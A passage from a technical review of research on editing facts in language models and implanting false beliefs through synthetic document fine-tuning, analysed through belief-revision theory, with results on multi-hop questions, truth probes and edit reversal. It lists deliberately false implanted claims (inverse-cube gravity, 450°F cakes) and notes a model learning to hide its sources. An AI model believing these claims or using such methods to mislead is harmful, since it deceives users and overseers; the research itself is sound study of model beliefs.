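Some rules allow more than one update. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but either person's father could be changed to match the other's. Dong and colleagues note that the edit alone doesn't determine which father to change, and their rules can represent both options. AGM leaves the same choice to the selection function.

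ChainEdit's gains are mostly limited to the kind of consequence it edits into the model. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B and combines the two kinds of composition into one score.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 58.7 | 37.4 |
| LoRA | 23.7 | 41.7 |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 65.7 | 51.0 |

With MEMIT, logical generalisation rose by 40 points and composition by only 3. In belief-change terms, ChainEdit adds sentences to the belief base but does not close the model's beliefs under logical consequence. A model that has learned "The tower is in Rome" and "The tower is in Italy" as two edits resembles Abe, who held his beliefs about the party and the politician separately. If a later edit moved the tower to Madrid, the model might still place it in Italy.

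Dong and colleagues also checked whether models failed because they lacked a linking fact, such as who Carl's spouse is, by testing only questions for which the model had that fact. Logical generalisation on these questions was 19.5 percent with MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, compared with 19.3 percent on the full set. With ChainEdit it was 71.0 percent. Missing linking facts therefore explain little of the failure. Without ChainEdit, putting the linking fact in the prompt doubled the composition score to 68.4 percent, but a prompt that names Rome's mayor contains the answer, so the model could have copied it.

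### Comparing an edited model with exact probabilities

RippleEdits tests consequences that are certain, or nearly so. The artificial world that Hase and colleagues built also covers consequences that are only probable.

The world has 100,000 facts and ten relations. Five of the relations depend on the other five; for example, citizenship depends on place of birth. The researchers generated 204 million tokens of sentences about this world, including some that contradict one another so that there is some uncertainty to model. They then trained an 83-million-parameter model on these sentences until it had memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

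The Bayesian model that serves as the standard works by counting sentences. If the corpus pairs subject s and relation r with the object o a total of n_o times, the probability of that object is:

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ_j (1 + n_j)

An edit counts as 1,000 further observations of the new fact, or as the smallest number that raises its probability to 0.95. For a fact that depends on another, the model averages over the possibilities:

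p(occupation) = Σ over schools of p(occupation | school) × p(school)

Suppose an edit raises a language model's probability that Arthur Green attended a certain architecture school to 0.95. If 60 percent of the school's students become architects, and 5 percent of other people do, the model's probability that he is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.57. If the model still gives 0.05, its estimate is too low by about 0.52.

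Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test cases and edited the language model with LoRA. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Correct answers about the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in probability, edited fact | 0.20 | 0.04 |
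| Average error in probability, dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

In one case, an edit changed the university that Grace Stone Coates had attended. That should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make that inference. Answers about other subjects hardly changed, so the edit was successful by the usual scores for efficacy and locality.

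The model's probabilities were already off by 0.34 before the edit, which added another 0.25 to the error. The logical tests show more clearly that the problem predated the edit. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but the model missed this by about as much before editing as after. It had memorised sentences containing "not", "and" and "or" without learning what the words mean. The edit did worsen one logical error by raising the probability of the new sentence without a matching rise for the same sentence followed by "is true". The average gap between the two increased from 0.38 to 0.53.

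An accuracy of 1 percent shows that the model almost never drew the new conclusion, but not how often it kept the old one, since any third occupation would also count as wrong.

### Multi-hop questions

In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) test whether a model applies an edit to its logical consequences. They use multi-hop questions, whose answers require chaining two or more facts. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept those in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. ChatGPT then wrote three questions for each chain. An edit changes one or more of the facts, and the model passes if it answers any of the three questions correctly.

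One chain links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's home town, Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should now answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. A second dataset uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as a new British prime minister.

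The table gives percentages for GPT-J on the invented edits. In the last column, the prompts include worked examples that encourage the model to write out its reasoning.

| Method | Recalls every fact in the chain | Multi-hop, direct answer | Multi-hop, written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
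| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

These figures reflect a September 2024 correction, when Zhong and colleagues revised the 3,000-question subset used for the tests because some of its edits conflicted with other questions. For example, the edit for one question might move the University of Glasgow to Beijing, while the answer to another depends on its being in Glasgow. Such conflicts matter most when researchers apply the edits for many questions at once. Some later work uses other baseline figures. For example, *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives unedited GPT-J's score as 43.4 percent.

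Either way, the unedited model failed more than half of the questions even though it could produce every fact they required. Markowitz and colleagues therefore treat its score as a rough upper limit for an edited model. A score of 7.4 percent after ROME edits does not mean the old belief survived in the other 92.6 percent of cases.

After ROME edits, the model recalled every fact in 84.6 percent of the chains. If it had combined those facts as well as before, it would have answered about 34 percent of the multi-hop questions (0.846 × 40.5). Its actual score was 27 points lower, and by this estimate, failures to recall the facts don't explain that part of the drop.

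Even this comparison is slightly unfair to the edited model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, point out that a model may answer a multi-hop question from a single memorised link between its start and its end. An unedited model can learn directly from plenty of text that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so it need not go through Paris. No such text exists for an invented edit. Part of the 27 points may reflect the loss of these shortcuts.

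K-Edit, a method from Markowitz and colleagues, adds edits that span two facts, such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty" after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister. On GPT-J, this raised direct multi-hop accuracy from 8.1 percent with MEMIT to 14.5 percent. When they left out every added edit that covered a link in the test questions, accuracy was still 11.5 percent. About half of the gain therefore extended to consequences that had not been edited in, which is better evidence of integration than ChainEdit's results. Synthetic document fine-tuning takes the idea much further, since its documents can spell out hundreds of consequences.

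### Why the model may look up the old answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism for the failures that fits the difference between the two kinds of composition. Suppose a developer has stored the Eiffel Tower's new location in an early layer, and someone asks which city Gustave Eiffel's best-known work is in.

1. The early layers process the words of the question. "Eiffel Tower" is not among them, so the edited layer returns something close to its original output.
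2. By the middle layers, the model has worked out that the question is about the tower, and the activations for the last token represent this.
3. Later feed-forward layers use that representation to look up the city.
4. The activations for a token pass through the layers in one direction only, so they cannot go back to the early layer that contains "Rome". The later layers, which the edit did not change, supply "Paris".

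The evidence comes from unedited GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Using the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that, at the last token, information about the intermediate subject (the tower, in our example) peaked in layers 15 to 17 and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Altering the activations in layers 17 to 19 to suppress the intermediate subject made the final answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect. When the question named that subject directly, the answer did not depend on information about it at the last token.

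The timing problem is reversed when the edited fact is the first step in the question. To name the mayor of the city where the tower stands, the model must retrieve "Rome" early enough for later layers to look up Rome's mayor. An edit in a late layer would supply "Rome" too late.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases by using ROME to edit different layers of GPT-J. It used 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. It also tested redundant editing, which writes the same fact into several layers. The table gives percentages, with locality measured separately on CounterFact.

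| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact first | Two-hop accuracy, edited fact second | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

With single edits, the two columns move in opposite directions, as the mechanism predicts. Edits in later layers help only a little when the edited fact comes second, but they also carry over less well to new wordings. The model gave the new answer to 79.7 percent of reworded direct questions after edits in layer 5, and to only 28.1 percent after edits in layer 20. Two-hop accuracy was about 5 percent of direct accuracy for layer 5, but 36 percent for layer 20. He and colleagues trace the weaker generalisation to the keys. The similarity between the subject's key in the original prompt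 and its key in a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

Writing the fact into six layers raised accuracy to 39.8 percent when the edited fact came second, but this figure overstates the improvement. The correct answer to these questions is the edited answer itself, so a model that outputs "Rome" too readily will score well. The locality of 17.0 percent suggests this happened, since the new answer had spread to most neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on the unedited first step was also lower, at 50.1 percent, compared with 74.9 percent after edits in layer 5 alone. When the edited fact came first and the correct answer was something else, editing six layers did not help.

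Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, changes the later layers more selectively. It first edits the early layers with an ordinary prompt, then edits later layers with a two-step prompt, which leads to the subject without naming it. On a subset of MQuAKE, IFMET answered 28.4 percent of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 15.9 percent for PMET, the method it builds on. Using the two-step prompt on early layers gave 15.1 percent, and using the ordinary prompt on later layers gave 17.7 percent. The full gain therefore required both editing the later layers and using the two-step prompt, which makes the model use those layers as it would in a multi-hop question.

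### Direct answers and written-out reasoning

If timing is the problem, having the model write out the intermediate steps should help. Once it has written "Gustave Eiffel's best-known work is the Eiffel Tower", the tower's name is part of its input, and the edited early layers can act on that name when the model predicts the next words.

The results only partly support this. In the MQuAKE tests, written-out reasoning raised ROME's score from 7.4 to 19.9 percent, while the unedited model's score hardly changed. On the dataset of real changes, it raised MEND's score from 16.0 to 38.2 percent, not far below the unedited model's 46.8 percent. But ROME reached only 11.3 percent on that dataset and MEMIT only 4.8 percent, although both had near-perfect recall of the individual facts.

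Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a purely mechanical explanation. For questions in which the edited fact comes late in the chain, written-out reasoning raised the rate of new answers after PMET edits from 6.5 to only 11.9 percent. The rate of old answers did not fall, at 41.9 percent without reasoning and 43.2 percent with it. GPT-J may reason too poorly to benefit. It dates from 2021 and was imitating a few examples in the prompt, whereas current reasoning models learn to work through problems during training. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models would behave.

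Good multi-hop scores do not prove that the old belief is gone, either. Zhong and colleagues tested MeLLo, a system that keeps the edits in a separate list and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It splits each question into simpler ones, has the model answer them, and replaces any answer that conflicts with the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9 percent of the questions correctly when it stored the edits for one question at a time, which is close to the unedited model's score on the original answers. Yet the model still held its old beliefs, and MeLLo relied on overriding the answers they produced at each step.

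### When a wrong answer is evidence of the old belief

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model asked for the mayor of the tower's city can fail in several ways. It might name the mayor of Paris, following the old chain, or answer "Rome", stopping at the intermediate step. It might also say that it doesn't know, or name someone unconnected with either city. Only naming the mayor of Paris suggests that the old belief survived, but accuracy scores count all four responses as wrong. The main results for MQuAKE, K-Edit and ChainEdit are accuracy scores.

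Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures on RippleEdits for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in a minority of failures, 20.5 to 27 percent. They abstained in 31 to 45 percent, with phrases such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and gave another wrong answer or irrelevant text in the rest.

An abstention after an edit is weak evidence that the model has lost a belief. Models also abstained with the "Imagine that" prompts, which cannot remove anything from the weights. With these prompts, GPT-NeoX abstained in 65 percent of its failures and LLaMA in 71 percent.

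Zhang and colleagues counted both new and old answers across their whole MQuAKE test set. The table gives percentages of questions that GPT-J answered directly.

| Method | New answer, edited fact early | Old answer, edited fact early | New answer, edited fact late | Old answer, edited fact late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.0 | 38.4 | 7.0 | 44.3 |
| PMET | 12.1 | 23.6 | 6.5 | 41.9 |
| IFMET | 20.2 | 20.2 | 33.4 | 24.3 |

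The strongest evidence of layering in these studies comes from multi-hop questions where the edited fact comes late. PMET edits had almost no effect on these questions. The model gave the old answer nearly as often as before, and it gave the new answer slightly less often than the unedited model did by coincidence. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' ablation tests, PMET-edited models gave the new answer to 88.2 percent of direct questions. The edited models used the new belief when a question named the subject but still used the old one for many questions that reached the subject indirectly.

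When the edited fact came early in the reasoning chain, PMET reduced old answers by 14.8 points but increased new ones by only 6.1. The other 8.7 points went to answers that followed from neither the old fact nor the new one. On these questions, the edit weakened the old belief's influence more than it established the new one's, which is closer to damaging the old belief than to adding a new one on top of it.

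He and colleagues found that some failures occur because the edit makes the new answer too strong. After an edit to the first fact, the model often gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, like the model that answers "Rome" when asked for a mayor. To measure how often this happened, they excluded the intermediate answer from the model's output. Correct answers rose from 85 to 121 with edits in layer 5, but only from 121 to 125 for the unedited model. On those 36 questions, the edited model could produce the right answer and failed only because it favored the intermediate one.

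He and colleagues also report that the original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46 percent of cases after an edit. They conclude that ROME adds a stronger competing signal and does not erase the old knowledge. Their conclusion fits the algebra of the method, but the 46 percent figure is weak support without the same count for a city that was never the answer.

An old answer to a multi-hop question can also come from a memorised shortcut. A model may have read that Gustave Eiffel's most famous work is in Paris, and could repeat this without using anything it believes about the tower itself. It would still hold a belief that conflicts with the edit, but as a separate entry in its belief base. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' suppression experiment on an edited model could distinguish such a shortcut from a surviving association with the tower. If suppressing "Eiffel Tower"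 in the middle layers also made "Paris" less likely, the old answer would be coming from the association, whereas if "Paris" stayed just as likely, the model would be using a shortcut that the edit never targeted.

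## When a trained belief behaves like a genuine one

After most of the edits described so far, models still used the old fact when a question depended on it indirectly. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) provides the strongest evidence that training can do more than add a new answer on top of an old one. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant false claims in models, then tested whether the new beliefs behaved like those learned in pre-training.

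### Building a world around a false claim

The procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. This reduces the problem of many possible worlds, because whoever writes the description decides what else changes. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year on Earth stays the same length.

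A language model then proposes document types and ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents contain 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on the mix of these documents and web pages, implanting one claim at a time.

They graded 24 false claims by plausibility. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date at which a model's training data ends.

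| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a different outcome |
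| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's president failed in December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

Training a model on claims about events after its cutoff is the least useful way to test whether fine-tuning removes beliefs. The model has no earlier belief about these events, so fine-tuning only has to add one. Even a perfect result wouldn't show what happens to an old belief that conflicts with a new one.

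The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to convince the target model of the claim, and the researchers used the most effective set. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence facts and edited these into the weights. This puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it works best with short subjects and objects, and a fact such as the margin of the Kansas vote needs more context. Adding many more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently improve AlphaEdit's results, so a shortage of data doesn't explain them.

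### Tasks, consequences and estimates

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model applies such a claim when nobody mentions it. They gave it practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also requested rough estimates, such as how much bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how quickly their ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the implanted claim or the true one, and they discarded ambiguous responses.

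SDF models generally applied the implanted claims in all three tests, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply them. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices in ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how to redesign a finance degree, the SDF model recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience and cited the invented research behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments for and against such courses and never mentioned the claim.

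Although the SDF training documents were all in English, the models expressed the implanted claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. AlphaEdit's single-sentence edits, by contrast, transferred poorly from English to Hindi, Chinese and Urdu.

These results look much more like closure than the multi-hop results did, but SDF has an advantage because its documents can state many of the consequences outright. The finance model's reasons came straight from the description of the invented world. A stricter test would remove every document that covers the consequence being tested, much as Markowitz and colleagues left out the added edits that overlapped with their test questions.

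Prompting did about as well as SDF on most of these tests. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the prompted model still had whatever stored its old belief. A fine-tuned model that applies a new claim widely may therefore still have its old belief too.

### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that Kansas voters had passed the 2022 amendment by 52 to 48 percent, when in fact they had rejected it. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both gave the true result.

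In other tests, the model had to find what was false in a text containing the implanted claim, or a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. SDF beliefs mostly survived, except for some egregious ones, and the models often defended them with details from the invented world. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question did not weaken the SDF beliefs, which is evidence against the idea that training had only attached the new answer to a few trigger words.

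A trained belief can persist even when the model revises its beliefs poorly. When the researchers pointed out that a claim conflicted with other facts about the world, SDF models often kept both beliefs and explained the conflict away with vague remarks about nuance. An agent following AGM would have given up one of them.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a model trained by SDF may still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model that had not been trained on a claim to pretend it was true. The model gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but much less often when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. They then created situations in which a false answer would cause harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF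 model. If SDF models are playing a role, they stay in it even when it conflicts with their training to avoid harm.

One kind of challenge did bring back many of the true answers. When the researchers gave SDF models what looked like web search results describing the real world, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But they also gave a model without SDF training fake results that supported the false claims. For most kinds of claim, this moved it towards the false answer about as far as the true results had moved the SDF models towards the true one. The return of the true answers is therefore better evidence of how readily these models accept search results than of whether the old belief survived.

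Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and used several methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its belief in the claims. The researchers suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning their own beliefs, so a future model that questions its beliefs more readily might react differently.

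### Cubic gravity and hot ovens

The model trained on the inverse cube law uses it to solve physics problems, but when asked to critique a text that states the law, it can identify the law as false. This fits layering, because each request brings out a different belief. The equivalent for the Eiffel Tower would be a model that plans a trip to Rome to see the tower, then marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as an error in someone's essay.

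A request for a critique implies that the text contains a mistake, so the model may simply have picked the most unusual statement. An experimenter could check this by asking the model to critique texts containing surprising but true claims. Even so, a model that had fully replaced the inverse square law would have no reason to find the inverse cube law unusual.

The cake claim had a different effect on Qwen3 32B. In one written chain of reasoning, the model mentions that 350°F is common advice but still chooses 450°F after considering both. This fits revision better, since the conflict is settled in favour of the new temperature. An agent who has changed their mind can also still believe that many recipes recommend 350°F, because that doesn't contradict the belief that 450°F is best.

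The evidence for revision would be stronger if the model reached the same conclusion every time. Across the six claims, Qwen rarely switched from one belief to the other while reasoning (in at most 10 percent of cases), but a layered model could show the same pattern if its first few words determined which belief the rest of the answer followed. Sampling many answers to the same question would show whether some start from 350°F and stay there.

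Slocum and colleagues rate both claims as egregious, so their plausibility ratings do not explain the contrast. The two cases come from different models and tests, so they show that both patterns occur, but not which is more common.

### What truth probes detect

A model could learn to defend a claim while its activations still represented the claim as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to questions about ordinary facts. They applied it to questions with two possible answers, the implanted one and the true one. They counted a case as an implanted belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the true answer as false. After SDF, the probe did so at a high rate for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

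The reversal also happened at a high rate after prompting, where it shows that the model is treating the new claim as true in the current context, not that training has erased the old belief. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's readings changed more for prompted models than for SDF models, as did the models' answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that a truth probe does more than detect endorsement. They trained another probe to separate falsehoods that people in a historical character's time believed from other falsehoods, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to their truth probe's. However, their probes might track likelihood instead of belief.

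For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained adversarial probes to find any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they did not implant. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Including implanted true claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising material from the synthetic documents.

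The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The claims about later events had no old belief to displace, so this test's best evidence of replacement is the three undetected claims about earlier events.

When the researchers left out the implanted true claims, the probes could also use traces of the synthetic documents. The probes then detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, but still often classified two of these claims as true.

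Slocum and colleagues caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Some of the features the probe relied on responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected their style. Other features responded to "what if" scenarios, which is more worrying because a model can reason within a hypothetical without believing it.

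If probes can't distinguish the new claim from true statements, that doesn't settle whether fine-tuning removed the old belief either. The probes looked for linear differences in one layer, and they tested how the model represents the new claim. The old association could still be present and determine the model's answer to a different question.

### Beliefs close to the implanted one

If a model has really adopted a claim, its internal representations of related claims should change too. The forum post that reported weaker belief in negations after SDF includes a test of this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The test used three false claims: the baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Each claim had a set of 20 statements that it makes more likely, such as "School curricula in 2025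 have been updated in the natural sciences", and their negations. The table gives the average change in a probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true.

| Implanted claim | Model size | The claim itself | Related beliefs | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
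| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The larger model took up the baking claim without a matching rise in the related beliefs, as we would expect if training had added a sentence without its consequences. The smaller model's related beliefs did rise, but so did some beliefs that should have stayed the same.

The training also made the probe worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between its average readings for the two fell from 0.88 to 0.73, so some of the changes in the table may reflect a weaker truth signal instead of changed beliefs. Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap almost as much, to 0.75, so false content isn't the only possible cause.

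### Why many varied documents work better than one sentence

To test the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Answers to direct questions hardly changed, but more variety greatly improved performance on tests of how far the model had integrated the claim.

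This may be because the gradients from forty thousand paraphrases overlap, so they repeatedly change the model's behavior in the same contexts, while textbooks, news stories and memos change it in different ones. A developer who trained only on rewordings of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could expect the model to answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, but should not rely on it to plan itineraries that place the tower there.

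How reliable the documents looked had little effect on the model's beliefs. Replacing the invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. When asked, the original Llama model rated documents on most of the topics as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. Consistency with the invented world and clear support for the claim had much larger effects than realism did. Training on the documents therefore doesn't seem to work like persuading a careful reader, who would consider whether the sources could be trusted.

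Plausibility mattered more, and the best predictor of success was how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning. This accounted for about 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims continued to increase with more. One such claim was that programmers routinely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. The model expressed this belief 80 percent of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50 percent after training on 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps.

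In this respect, SDF is closer to semi-revision than to AGM revision, because well-entrenched beliefs can prevent a model from fully accepting the claim.

### A new belief that depends on the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe a method that reproduces much of SDF's effect without training the model on the claim itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a marked section stating the claim. They then used the same kind of section in the prompt to state a claim the model had never trained on. They counted an answer as a belief only if the model relied on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent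 after 10,000.

On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model's results were close to those of ordinary SDF, except for claims about events after the cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to find the ten words ranked highest from the model's activations, and counted how many were words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after a false claim, the average count was 0.53 for the original model and 0.01 for the trained model, the same as for true claims.

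This result complicates the case that fine-tuning replaces beliefs. Training on a new claim included nothing meant to remove the model's old belief. In a separate test without the marked section, the trained model believed the false claims only as much as the original model did. A model can therefore apply a new claim widely, with little internal sign that the claim is false, and still use its old belief in other contexts. In that case, training has layered the new belief over the old one, and the prompt determines which one the model uses.

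Part of the drop in the internal measure reflects a general weakening of the signal, because training also reduced the count for false statements outside the marked section, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The count also did not predict which claims the model would defend. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using claims without citing the prompt, which may have taught it to hide its source without believing the claims more firmly.

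The two methods differed more clearly when the user challenged the model. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model maintained the claim in 0.6 percent of conversations, the trained model in 47 percent, and the model with reinforcement learning in 55 percent. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single claim resisted more often. They also did better on questions that assumed the true fact, where the model had to contradict the user to maintain the false claim.

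Ordinary SDF produced firmer beliefs, but it also made models worse at telling invented things from real ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the model trained on prompted claims and 0.34 for models trained by ordinary SDF. Confidence that real things were real hardly changed. Some of the firmness of an SDF belief may therefore come from a general tendency to accept invented things as real.

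## Whether the old belief comes back: reversal, relearning and the recovery postulate

A belief that no longer shows in a model's answers may still be present in its weights. Researchers test this by changing the model again. They delete part of an edited matrix, fine-tune the model on something unrelated, or reteach some of the facts it was meant to forget. If the model answers "Paris" again after a change that contained no information about the Eiffel Tower, and it did not just guess, it had kept the old answer in some form.

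### Deleting an edit from the weights

Youssef and colleagues reversed edits using only the edited model. They split the edited matrix into rank-one parts with singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues used on attention heads. Each part has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ, the singular value. An edit has to outweigh the answer the model would otherwise give, so they expected to find it among the parts with the largest singular values. They deleted the k largest parts and kept the rest.

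Suppose an edited matrix has only two parts. One returns 10 units for "Rome" when the key is (1, 0), and the other returns 1 unit for "Paris" when the key is (0, 1). A prompt with the key (0.6, 0.8) then gets 6 units for "Rome" and 0.8 for "Paris". If we delete the larger part, the same prompt gets 0.8 units for "Paris" and none for "Rome".

The researchers tried this on 310 successful ROME edits from CounterFact, one per model, and checked whether the next token matched the original model's. The table gives percentages for k = 1 and for the best k up to 15.

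| Model | Original answer, k = 1 | Original answer, best k | Edited answer, best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest part was almost parallel to ROME's change (a cosine of 0.98), so deleting it was nearly enough to undo the edit. In Llama 3 the cosine was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several parts. Besides restoring the top answer, the deletion brought the model's next-token probabilities as a whole closer to the original's. For GPT-J, the KL divergence from the original probabilities, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 11.6 to 0.2.

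In about 14 percent of the Llama 3 cases, the model gave neither the original answer nor the edited one. For example, the original model's answer for the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship was "Canada", and an edit changed it to Belgium. After the deletion, the model's output was "the United States".

If ROME had destroyed everything the model knew about a fact, deleting the largest parts could not have brought the right answer back so often. But the result doesn't show that the edited matrix still held "Paris" for the trained prompt. In the illustration, a prompt with the key (1, 0) gets nothing at all after the deletion, because the edit had overwritten the old value there. When an edit is much stronger than the rest of the matrix, deleting the largest part leaves approximately:

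(I − uuᵀ) W (I − vvᵀ)

This matrix is the original W without its response to the edit's input direction v or any output along the edit's output direction u. For ROME, v is parallel to C⁻¹k*, not to k*, so the matrix can still produce some of the old value at the trained prompt. Other layers may supply the rest. An experimenter could measure their contribution by switching off the edited layer's output at the subject's name and counting how often "Paris" returns. Whatever its source, the original answer survived the edit and was overridden by a stronger signal, as we would expect if the edit had added a belief without removing the old one.

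Other methods are harder to reverse. With MEMIT, the original answer returned in up to 75 percent of cases on Mistral 7B and 55 percent on Qwen 2.5. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best result was 64 percent, which required deleting 2,162 parts from every edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's changes stand out less because the method keeps them away from directions that existing knowledge uses. That makes the edit harder to find, but it doesn't mean AlphaEdit removes more of the old answer. In Xie and colleagues' tests, putting a summary before the prompt brought back the old answer more often after AlphaEdit than after any other method.

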